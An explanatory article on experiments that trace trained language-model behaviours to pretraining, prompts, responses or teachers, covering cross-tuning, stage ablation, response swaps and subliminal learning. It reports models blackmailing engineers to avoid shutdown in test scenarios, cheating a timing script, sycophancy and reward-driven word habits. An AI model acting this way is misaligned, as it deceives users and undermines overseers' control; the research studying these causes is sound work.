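# Finding the cause of a trained behaviour by transferring it between models

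## What does it mean to find the cause of a trained behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a chatbot is one trained further to answer as an assistant. A trained behaviour is anything the model does regularly because of its training, such as refusing certain requests or overusing a word. Many of these behaviours are harmless, but some are not. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from tests with fictional dilemmas in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

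Developers look for the cause of a behaviour mainly because the fix depends on it. If a reward encouraged the behaviour, they can change the reward, but a behaviour learned from the pretraining text may reappear in every assistant they build on the same pretrained model. The cause is hard to find because training has several stages, each with several components, and nothing in the finished model shows which component had which effect.

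### How developers make a language model

The network consists of layers of simple computing units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. A current model has billions of weights, and after training they stay the same from prompt to prompt. The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt on the way to an answer.

Training changes the weights in small steps. The network receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is high when the token that actually follows had a low probability. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and the *optimizer* is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes of the weights. In its simplest form:

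new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Developers of language models mostly use a more elaborate optimizer, such as AdamW, which stores running averages of past gradients alongside the weights and uses them in later updates. These averages are called the *optimizer state*. A *random seed* determines the random choices a program makes. In fine-tuning, these are the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) points out.

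Developers repeat the step over a long sequence of datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this sequence into pretraining, on an enormous and varied body of material, and post-training, which adapts the result to its intended use. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents fluently but may well continue a question with another question.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative size of the training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material that strengthens code, mathematics and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of training for work with long texts. Post-training of the reasoning version begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate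 example responses to prompts. Next, preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Finally, in *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the larger model, the stages that produce the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

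Base models and assistants are less distinct than their names suggest. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data, so its base model had trained on assistant-like text before SFT.

The example responses in SFT often come from another model, called the *teacher*. The model that trains on them is the *student*. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the teacher is more powerful than the student, but an experiment on inherited habits doesn't require this. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model at one moment in training. Some checkpoints contain only the weights, but the experiments in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) start from an OLMo 2 checkpoint that also contains the optimizer state.

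Training every weight is expensive, and many experiments use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product counts as a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together contain about half a million. The correction is also separate from W, so a researcher can remove it or attach it to another copy of the same base model.

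### Where the cause could lie

Each stage adds its own suspects.

| Point in training | Candidate causes |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | documents that show or describe the behaviour; the mixture of sources |
| SFT | the prompts; the responses; the teacher that wrote them |
| Preference tuning and RL | the choice of better and worse responses; the reward; the model's own sampled responses |
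| Any stage | the random seed; the learning rate and other settings; the optimizer state |

These causes can also reinforce one another, as in a minor but well-documented case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that began with GPT-5.1, whose successors mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for that personality tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. But the habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward made the words more frequent in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used as SFT data. Mentions of goblins also increased in GPT-5.5, which never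 launched with the Nerdy personality.

For GPT-5.5, then, "the reward" and "the SFT data" are both reasonable answers, though one is a more direct cause than the other. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in the behaviour afterwards cannot show whether either change alone would have been enough.

### Why comparing two finished models does not identify a cause

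Suppose, for illustration, that Olmo 3 Think 32B flatters its users less than Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size. The two models were pretrained on different text, Olmo on about a sixth as much by Ettinger and colleagues' count, and every later dataset and reward also differed. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain why one model flatters less. Alibaba has not released the base model of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot even check whether the gap in flattery existed before post-training.

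Comparing more models does not necessarily reveal the cause. Suppose that, among fifty models, those trained on a certain SFT dataset flatter users more. If the companies that use this dataset also tend to reward their models for users' approval, those rewards may be causing the flattery instead. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a third factor causing both. An intervention that changes only A can distinguish between these explanations.

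A before-and-after comparison within one company is better, but only if little else changed in between. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI discussed an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. The update combined several changes, including changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic in combination. If so, a search for a single responsible change would have failed.

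Researchers who study RL can also mistake the cause of a behaviour because they often start from models whose earlier training data nobody outside the company has seen. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if those data already contain the test questions, a meaningless reward can seem to work as well as a correct one. The remedy is access to the whole course of training. Olmo 3 comes with its data and intermediate checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage of a more recent open model. Only the developer of a closed model can run most of the experiments described below.

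### Taking an ingredient out and putting it in

Researchers have two basic experiments. Both start from a *donor*, a model or training run that has the behaviour, and a *recipient* that lacks it or shows it less. In an *ablation*, the researcher removes or disables one ingredient of the donor and checks whether the behaviour goes away. In a *transplant*, the researcher copies one ingredient from the donor to the recipient, leaves everything else in the recipient unchanged, and checks whether the behaviour appears in the resulting *hybrid*.

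Geneticists run the same two kinds of test when they knock out a gene in an animal that has a trait, or insert the gene into an animal that lacks it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives "knockout" as another name for ablation in neural networks.

An ingredient is *sufficient* if adding it to a given recipient produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if a given donor loses the behaviour without it. Both definitions are relative to a particular model. For example, a dataset of French dialogues might make one base model curt but have no effect on another that can't read French. The dataset would then be sufficient for the first model but not the second, and it would be meaningless to call it sufficient or insufficient in general.

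Even within a single donor, a cause can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose that the donor's training data include two batches of flattering responses, and that either batch alone would make the model a flatterer. Transplanting either batch would transfer the flattery, but ablating only one would not remove it, because the other is enough to produce it. A researcher who ran only these single-batch ablations would wrongly rule out both batches as causes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same pattern for components inside an idealised network and attributes it to redundancy. A cause can also be necessary without being sufficient. A model must be able to write code to have a habit of writing insecure code, but nobody would expect the ability alone to produce the habit.

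Researchers who remove an ingredient must also decide what, if anything, replaces it. Inside a network, they can set a component to zero, but *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that this may cause disruptions that never occur in normal use. Researchers often use the component's average value instead. With training data, they can delete examples and train on less, or replace them with other examples. These experiments may give different answers.

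### Measuring how much of the behaviour moves

Behaviours rarely appear or vanish completely, so researchers need a measure of degree. The *recovery fraction* is the share of the gap between recipient and donor that a transplant closes:

recovery fraction = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is a score on the same test, such as the percentage of prompts on which the model flatters the user. A value of 0 means the transplant did not change the score, and a value of 1 (or 100%) means the hybrid scores the same as the donor. For an ablation, the share is the drop in the donor's score divided by the same gap.

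The recovery fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Beyond Learning* (2026), on transplants of network modules between two related models, lists a case in which the recipient scored 6%, the donor 8% and the hybrid 12%. The formula gives (12 − 6) / (8 − 6), or 300%. The hybrid did beat its donor, but the fraction is this large mostly because the donor and recipient scores differed by only 2 percentage points. Negative values mean that the recipient moved away from the donor. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), on transplants of activations between runs of the same model on different prompts, the shifts in one model lay between −0.33 and 0.01 of the natural difference. Reports of a recovery fraction should therefore include the three raw scores.

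An invented example shows how the two experiments fit together. A laboratory has two base models, A and B, and two SFT datasets, also A and B. It trains each base model on each dataset and measures how often each of the four resulting models flatters the user.

| | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | 60% | 10% |
| **Base B** | 50% | 5% |

Replacing data B with data A adds 50 percentage points in base A (from 10 to 60) and 45 points in base B (from 5 to 50), so the average data effect is 47.5 points. Replacing base B with base A adds 10 points with data A and 5 points with data B, so the average base effect is 7.5 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the data effects in the two bases, 50 − 45 = 5 points.

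If the donor is base A with data A (60%) and the recipient is base B with data B (5%), the gap is 55 points. Transplanting data A into base B raises the rate from 5% to 50%, which recovers 45/55, or 82%, of the gap. In the ablation, replacing data A with data B in base A lowers the rate from 60% to 10%, which removes 50/55, or 91%, of the gap. Both experiments test the same ingredient, data A, but the transplant tests it in base B and the ablation tests it in base A.

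The shares for different ingredients need not add up to 100% either. Transplanting base A (base A with data B) recovers 5/55, or 9%, so the two transplants total 91%. Removing base A from the donor loses 10/55, or 18%, so the two ablations total 109%. The totals differ because five points of flattery appear only when base A and data A are combined. Neither transplant includes that combination and both ablations break it, so the transplants omit those points and the ablations count them twice. The average effects, 47.5 and 7.5, do add up to 55, but only because averaging assigns half of this interaction to each ingredient. That equal split is a convention, so "86% data, 14% base" is not a fact about either model alone.

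The interaction in this table depends on the scale used to measure it. Data A adds more points in base A than in base B, but it multiplies the rate by six in base A and by ten in base B, so base B is more receptive when the effect is measured as a ratio. Small effects also need many measurements. With 1,000 independent test prompts per model, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.5 points, so an interaction of 5 points is barely distinguishable from chance. That standard error does not include the variation between training runs with different seeds. To account for this variation, Itzhak and colleagues, whose experiment has the same two-by-two form, trained each combination with three seeds.

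### What researchers can move

A *dataset* is the easiest thing to transfer, because any language model can be trained on the same text. The researcher trains the recipient on the donor's training data. A narrower test keeps the prompts fixed and transfers only the *responses*, which separates the effect of what users asked from the effect of how a teacher answered.

*Weights* can be copied directly between models, as whole layers, single components or a LoRA correction, without any new training. The recipient has to resemble the donor closely, because each layer depends on the outputs of its neighbours, so a failed transplant is weak evidence. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports almost no effect from moving single blocks between small models, but adds that this cannot show that the blocks carry nothing, because the new model's internal coordinates differ from those the block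 was trained with.

A researcher can transfer *activations* while the model processes a prompt, by recording them in one run and writing them into another. The change lasts only until the second run ends. A researcher can also copy *optimizer state*, the least obvious candidate, separately from the weights, as in the experiments of *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026), but the copy doesn't affect the recipient's behaviour until training resumes.

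## Does the behaviour come from pretraining, from the prompts or from the responses?

Itzhak and colleagues ran a real experiment with the same design as the invented one on flattery, using two base models and two SFT datasets. They measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For example, the framing effect leads people to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good.

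Language models make many of the same errors. Earlier work found that they usually make more of them after instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers), which suggests that the instruction data is the cause. But the base model could already have the tendency and show it only after learning to answer questions. In that case almost any instruction data would bring it out.

### Exchanging the instruction data of two base models

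The two base models were OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks, each with one question and one answer.

The fine-tuned models had quite different biases. One test of *belief bias* measures whether a model judges a logical argument by how believable it is. The base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 (OLMo) and −0.03 (T5), but the fine-tuned models scored −0.32 (OLMo) and 0.50 (T5). So the difference emerged during fine-tuning, though the instruction data may not have caused it, because OLMo and T5 were already different models before fine-tuning.

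In *cross-tuning*, the researchers trained each of the two base models on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave twelve models.

They measured 32 biases. Each test compares a neutral prompt with a version that adds something that should trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new purpose. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1, and is positive if the answer shifts in the direction typical of people. Thirty of the biases have 1,000 test cases each.

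A model's 32 scores make up its *bias vector*. This vector places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers could then ask whether the twelve points form tighter groups when sorted by base model or by instruction data. One measure of this is the *silhouette*. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

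silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 if the grouping explains nothing. The *Calinski–Harabasz index* compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, and higher values are again better. For comparison, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models at random and with K-means, an algorithm that looked for two groups without using information about how the models were trained. They repeated the analysis with longer vectors of 6,000 scores, one for each of 200 scenarios per bias across 30 biases.

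| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Calinski–Harabasz, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores | Calinski–Harabasz, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.069 | 0.006 | 1.087 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.651 | 0.034 | 1.440 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 2.753 | 0.066 | 1.967 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 2.530 | 0.052 | 1.895 |

Grouping by base model gives the highest score in every column. To check whether the scores could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and counted a score as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. All four scores for the base model were significant. The scores for instruction data were significant only with the longer vectors, so the data also had an effect, but a weaker one.

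Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The evidence supports that ranking, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base (1.327 against 1.183). Much of the remaining variation comes from the seed. On status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, three OLMo models trained on the same Tulu-2 data with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

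Belief bias gives the clearest result for a single behaviour. These are the averages over three seeds:

| | Tulu-2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-7B** | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| **T5-11B** | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the data changes the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while swapping the base model changes it by 0.28 or 0.33. However, the original models differed by 0.82 (from −0.32 to 0.50), and their reproductions, OLMo with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan, differ by only 0.30. The experiment therefore did not reproduce most of the difference that motivated it.

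The likely reason is that the researchers cut costs by training with LoRA and reducing Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models had made at least 85% of the originals' progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a model can gain the original's knowledge without gaining all its biases. If full finetuning on all of Flan gave T5 the rest of its belief bias, the table understates the effect of the data.

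Other biases depend more on the data, though a single conclusion about all 32 biases hides this. On the halo effect, which is letting one good trait influence the whole judgement, OLMo models scored between 0.22 and 0.35 after training on Tulu-2, and between 0.09 and 0.14 after training on Flan.

Itzhak and colleagues also examined six models released by other groups, three built on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Those groups had trained all the weights, without LoRA, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. With the longer vectors, the silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees with the main result and removes the worry about LoRA, but it's weak evidence. Itzhak and colleagues mark none of these figures as significant, and six models are too few to expect significance.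 There are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three, so even the best split would come up by chance one time in ten.

"Pretraining" here also includes architecture and size, because OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in both as well as in their training text, and cross-tuning doesn't separate these differences. To find out whether the text matters, someone would have to pretrain the same network on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered and rejected as too expensive.

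### Leaving out a whole stage

A developer with access to its own base models can run a simpler experiment by stopping training early. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on the usual Gemini data. The team then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through RL and the other later stages.

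The team gave the models ethical dilemmas and recorded how often they chose wrongly or noticed that they were in a test. It also counted refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the script that timed it. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models and the production models scored much the same throughout, which surprised the team.

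This experiment ablates every training stage after SFT, and those stages were not necessary for the behaviours measured. Google DeepMind credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT". One reader of the post asked how much each contributes, but the results can't separate their effects because both models in each comparison share the same pretraining and the same kind of SFT.

The results also don't rule out RL as an earlier cause. If a previous Gemini model wrote some of the SFT responses, and that model had acquired a habit through RL, the new model could pick up the habit by imitation. OpenAI describes a similar loop in its account of the goblins. Another reader asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with special instructions in its prompt, which would also teach the new model another model's behaviour.

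The finding may also be specific to Google's models. A commenter suggested that the company's RL for safety might be ineffective, in which case removing it would change little. The team warns against extending the claim to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

Leaving out a stage in the middle is harder, because the later stages then have to start from somewhere else. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage by comparing the real model with one that never went through it:

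effect of a stage = score of the actual model − score of the model trained without that stage

The score can be any measure of behaviour, but the researchers mostly use the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose training has three stages and they want to measure the effect of stage 2. They take the checkpoint saved at the end of stage 1 and run stage 3 on it, with the same data and settings as before.

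The optimizer needs a decision too. Zhang and colleagues study an optimizer with *momentum*, which moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients, called the velocity. Leaving out a small correction that shrinks the weights, each step is:

velocity = μ × old velocity + gradient

new weights = old weights − learning rate × velocity

With a typical μ of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts for about 35% of its original size, and one from fifty steps ago for about 0.5%. When Zhang and colleagues resume training after the gap, they reset the velocity and restart the learning-rate schedule, because developers usually run the stages as separate jobs, each starting from a saved checkpoint. After the reset, the missing stage can affect the results only through the weights it would have changed. In a pipeline that carries the optimizer state from one stage to the next, the same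 procedure would remove both the stage and its leftover momentum.

For a short disturbance within a stage, such as a few batches of mislabelled images, they skip only those updates. The learning-rate schedule continues, and the velocity stays unchanged until the next update they apply.

Retraining for every question takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues also estimate the effect of a training stage from records of the original run. They start with the change that one update made to the weights and velocity, approximate how each later update would have enlarged or shrunk it, and convert the resulting change in the final weights into a change in the score. They then add up the score changes from all the updates in the stage.

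These estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining. For a Gemma 3 language model that learned to detect toxic comments in three stages, the correlations across test examples were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For a network that classified photographs of faces, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. A high correlation shows that the method identifies which examples a stage helped or hurt most, though its estimates of how large those effects were could still be wrong.

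The method is least reliable for judging the effect of pretraining, because the bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of updates after the start of the stage being studied, and pretraining is the first stage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for large models.

Adding up the scores of single updates can also mislead when two stages teach the same thing, like the two batches of flattering responses in the earlier example. Each stage may score near zero, which makes the pair's total near zero too, even though leaving out both would remove the behaviour.

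Actual retraining avoids that error if both stages are left out, but leaving out pretraining reveals little about the cause of a particular habit. A network without pretraining can barely write a sentence after SFT, so pretraining is necessary for almost everything an assistant does. To learn whether one company's pretraining causes a particular habit, researchers have to replace it with another company's, as in cross-tuning.

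### Keeping the prompts and changing the teacher

Replacement can also separate the effects of SFT prompts from those of SFT responses. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published another informal post on a method it calls *post-training diffing*, after the programmers' word for comparing two versions of a file. The work began because the team had found that when SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the training responses that show it works surprisingly badly.

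The post offers seven possible explanations for why a trait persists after such filtering:

| Explanation | How the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and the model extends them to stronger forms. |
| Subliminal learning | Responses pass on the trait of the teacher that wrote them, even if they have nothing visibly to do with it. |
| Pretraining persona lock-in | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and the model adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining. |
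| Post-training persona lock-in | The remaining responses fit a kind of assistant that would also have the trait. |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts don't settle what to do in the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining. |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts produces the trait, even with faultless responses. |
| Pretraining prior lock-in | The trait would appear after any SFT data whatever. |

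The team studied three traits of Gemini. *Date confusion* is doubt that the year is really 2026. The model is given 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026, and the score is the percentage of runs in which it expresses this doubt in its reasoning or answer. The *blackmail* score is the percentage of runs in which the model uses blackmail in a modified version of a contrived workplace scenario. For *negative emotion*, the user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and the score is the average intensity of its distress, from 0 to 10. Another language model grades all three traits.

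The method needs two pipelines that differ in their base models, prompts and responses, where only one produces the traits. Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Flash as the pipeline with the traits and Olmo 3 as the one without. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original Olmo set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote a new one. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

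Two of these runs provide most of the evidence. In the first, the Flash base model is trained on Olmo's prompts and responses. If a trait persists, it probably comes from pretraining, although it is also possible that neither company's SFT data determines the trait and the two base models have different defaults. The second run uses the same prompts with Gemini's responses. If a trait appears in this run but not in the first, the responses must be the cause, because they are the only difference between the two runs.

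Date confusion and blackmail followed this last pattern. Both persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and went away with Olmo's. Responses from Kimi and GLM did not preserve them either, so the result is not specific to the Olmo set. Pretraining prior lock-in is false for these two traits, because some SFT data removes them. The traits also persisted without Gemini's own SFT prompts.

Students' scores rose and fell with their teachers', but the teachers were more confused about the date than their students and less inclined to blackmail. If students just copied their teachers' traits, we would not expect both differences. Google DeepMind also argues that subliminal learning is unlikely because teacher and student started from different initial weights, a condition that later experiments test directly.

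Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's and hardly depended on the teacher. Olmo's prompts may never include situations that show the model how to take repeated criticism, or some of Gemini's SFT prompts may provoke frustrated responses that Flash then imitates. The team did not investigate further. Olmo's base model scored lower than Flash on Olmo's data, so the trait also seems to depend partly on the base model. Since the three traits have different sources, Google DeepMind doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" explains them all.

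This result doesn't contradict cross-tuning, where the base model mattered more than the data. The two experiments varied different things, and how much of a difference a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the experiment. Itzhak and colleagues exchanged both the base models and the instruction datasets. They had chosen the two pairs because the finished models had opposite biases, a difference that could have come from the base models or the data. Google DeepMind kept the base model the same and compared a teacher that had two conspicuous traits with teachers that had them to a lesser degree.

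The design also doesn't show how much the base model contributes to date confusion or blackmail. All the models trained on Gemini's responses were Flash models, so the results show only that those responses are sufficient to produce the traits in Flash. Testing whether they would also produce the traits in Olmo's base model would require a separate experiment.

Date confusion may not be specific to Gemini either. In a quick test, a reader of Google DeepMind's post found that two models from Gemma, Google's family of open models, doubted the date only slightly more than a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The method traces the difference between two pipelines, so it does not explain why language models doubt the date at all.

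### Replacing a few hundred responses

The team next asked which of Gemini's 10,000 responses contributed to the behaviour. Testing them one by one would take thousands of training runs, so the team trained Flash on mixtures of Gemini's responses to some prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest.

It began with random mixtures, in which chance decides whose response to use for each prompt. These provide a baseline. If every response contributes equally and the contributions simply add up, a mixture with a share p of Gemini responses should score:

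expected score = Olmo score + p × (Gemini score − Olmo score)

Here "Olmo score" and "Gemini score" are Flash's scores after training on only that model's responses. By this formula, a random 7% of Gemini's responses should recover 7% of the gap. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini responses grew. Blackmail was noisier and needed fewer Gemini responses than the formula predicts. Google DeepMind takes the gradual increases as mild support for the persona explanations, since more data from an assistant with a certain character would strengthen that character. The increases would fit simple generalisation about as well.

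Then came the targeted mixtures. The team guessed which prompts might matter and used a language model to find them. A prompt counted if either Gemini's or Olmo's response had the feature in question:

- 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date
- 540 where a response involved roleplay
- 210 where a response was a refusal
- 89 refusals within WildGuardMix, one of the datasets in Olmo's SFT data
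- 2,327 where a response mentioned that the situation might be a simulation

For most of these sets, the team trained four models. The outcome for the prompts with dates was:

| 734 prompts with dates | Other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | appears |
| dropped | Olmo's responses | stays nearly absent |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | disappears |
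| dropped | Gemini's responses | barely changes |

The responses to 7% of the prompts thus decided whether Flash doubted the date, a far larger effect than the random mixtures would predict for so small a share. Blackmail followed the same pattern. Swapping in Gemini's responses to the 540 roleplay prompts brought the behaviour out, and swapping in Olmo's removed it. Dropping the same prompts made almost no difference to either trait.

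### Why swapping removes a trait and dropping does not

Dropping the date prompts removes the Gemini responses that most directly teach Flash to doubt the date. Flash still learns from 9,266 other Gemini responses, and whatever they have in common with the deleted ones can be enough to produce the same doubt. A swap removes the same responses but replaces them with 734 from a model that handles dates differently, and these can outweigh the influence of the other 9,266.

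Simple addition is enough to produce all four results. In an invented example, Gemini's responses to the date prompts push Flash towards doubt with a total strength of 40, and Gemini's other responses add another 30. Olmo's responses to each set of prompts push equally hard the other way, and Flash doubts the date whenever the sum is positive.

- With Gemini's responses throughout, the sum is 40 + 30 = 70, and Flash doubts the date.
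- Dropping the date prompts leaves 30, so the doubt remains.
- Swapping in Olmo's responses to them gives −40 + 30 = −10, and the doubt disappears.
- With Olmo's responses everywhere except on the date prompts, the sum is 40 − 30 = 10, so the doubt appears.
- Dropping the date prompts from the all-Olmo data leaves −30, and there is no doubt.

The example shows that the date responses can be the strongest influence even though deleting them has no effect, as long as the other responses have a weak influence in the same direction. The example is simplified: the smooth curve for the random mixtures shows that real models don't switch at a threshold.

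The cause of that weaker effect is unknown, and Google DeepMind leaves two possibilities open. Flash may be learning from mild versions of the doubt that the filter missed, or it may be inferring from the remaining responses what sort of assistant it is meant to be.

The post describes the date and roleplay prompts as "sufficient and necessary" for their respective traits. By the definitions used here, Gemini's responses to those prompts are sufficient in a Flash model otherwise trained on Olmo's responses. They are necessary only in a weaker sense, since the trait disappears when Olmo's responses replace them but survives when they are removed without replacement. The result also depends on which responses replace them. Responses from another teacher that expressed the same doubt about the date would presumably have left the trait in place.

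A developer who tested the date prompts only by deleting them would conclude that they were harmless and look for the cause elsewhere, but rewriting the responses with a different teacher would solve the problem by changing 7% of the data. Google DeepMind adds that this makes swapping responses a poor imitation of filtering, the method whose failure the team set out to explain, which is why it also tested deleting the prompts.

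The team compares its method with *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another. Researchers in that field generally prefer this to setting activations to zero, because zeros can disrupt the model. Deleting training examples has a milder version of the same problem. It changes which prompts the model trains on, and deleting most of them may make the model overfit the rest. A swap keeps all 10,000 prompts and changes only how the teacher answers them.

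The analogy with activation patching is limited, because patching leaves the weights fixed and has an immediate effect. After a swap, the model goes through a whole training run, in which other examples can reinforce or counteract the change. Each swap also takes far more compute, so researchers can test only a handful.

Google DeepMind also contrasts swapping with data attribution. Most attribution methods estimate what would happen if a few examples were removed from the data. That works when the behaviour depends on those few examples, but not when any sufficiently large part of the data would produce it, because the estimated effect of each small removal is close to zero.

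### How specific the findings are

The evidence about dates is stronger than the evidence about blackmail. Of the sets the team tried, only the date prompts changed date confusion by more than expected from the random mixtures. This makes it unlikely that swapping just any distinctive group of responses would have had the same effect.

Nearly every set affected blackmail, so it had no such specific source. The effect was clearest when a few Gemini responses were mixed into data that were otherwise Olmo's. Gemini's responses to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays roles, and that the roleplay responses pass this tendency on. That is plausible for a scenario so obviously staged, but the refusals had a similar effect, so roleplay can't be the only way the behaviour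 transfers.

The choice of Olmo creates a further difficulty for blackmail. The comparison assumes that the Olmo pipeline lacks the trait, but Olmo's finished model may just be too weak to blackmail anyone. It almost never noted in its reasoning that blackmail was possible. For the Flash models, the rate can be split into two parts:

blackmail rate = share of runs that recognise the opportunity × share of those runs that use it

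(This assumes that a model blackmails only if it first recognises that it could.) Flash trained on Olmo's responses recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Flash models, and was the least likely of them to use it. So a lack of ability can explain why Olmo itself doesn't blackmail, but not most of the difference between the Flash models, which are the basis for the conclusion about responses.

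Chance is harder to rule out. The post describes four runs for most sets, one for each row of the table above, with no repeats under different seeds. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, changing only the seed sometimes reversed the sign of a bias. The date result is large and fits the smooth curve of the random mixtures, so repeated runs would probably show it too. The blackmail scores were noisy even in the random mixtures, and a single run with 89 exchanged responses is weak evidence that so few examples matter.

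The team chose the sets by guessing, except for WildGuardMix, which it chose after testing each dataset in Olmo's SFT data separately. Guessing worked for dates, where the connection is obvious, but it would have missed the responsible examples if they had shared a feature nobody thought to look for.

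## How can a trait pass through data that does not show it?

Google DeepMind's seven explanations for a trait that survives filtering include *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to it. To study this effect, researchers collect training data from a model that has a trait, remove everything that shows the trait, and train another model on the rest. If the trait appears anyway, the visible content of the data can't be the cause.

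Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

### The original experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), repeated the experiment in these steps:

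1. They give the teacher a *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes the conversation. It tells the teacher that it loves cats and should let this love show in its answers.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a student on these answers. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
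5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

The main control is another student trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the animal prompt. Both datasets went through the same filter and differ only in the teacher's prompt, so a reliable difference between the students must come from that prompt.

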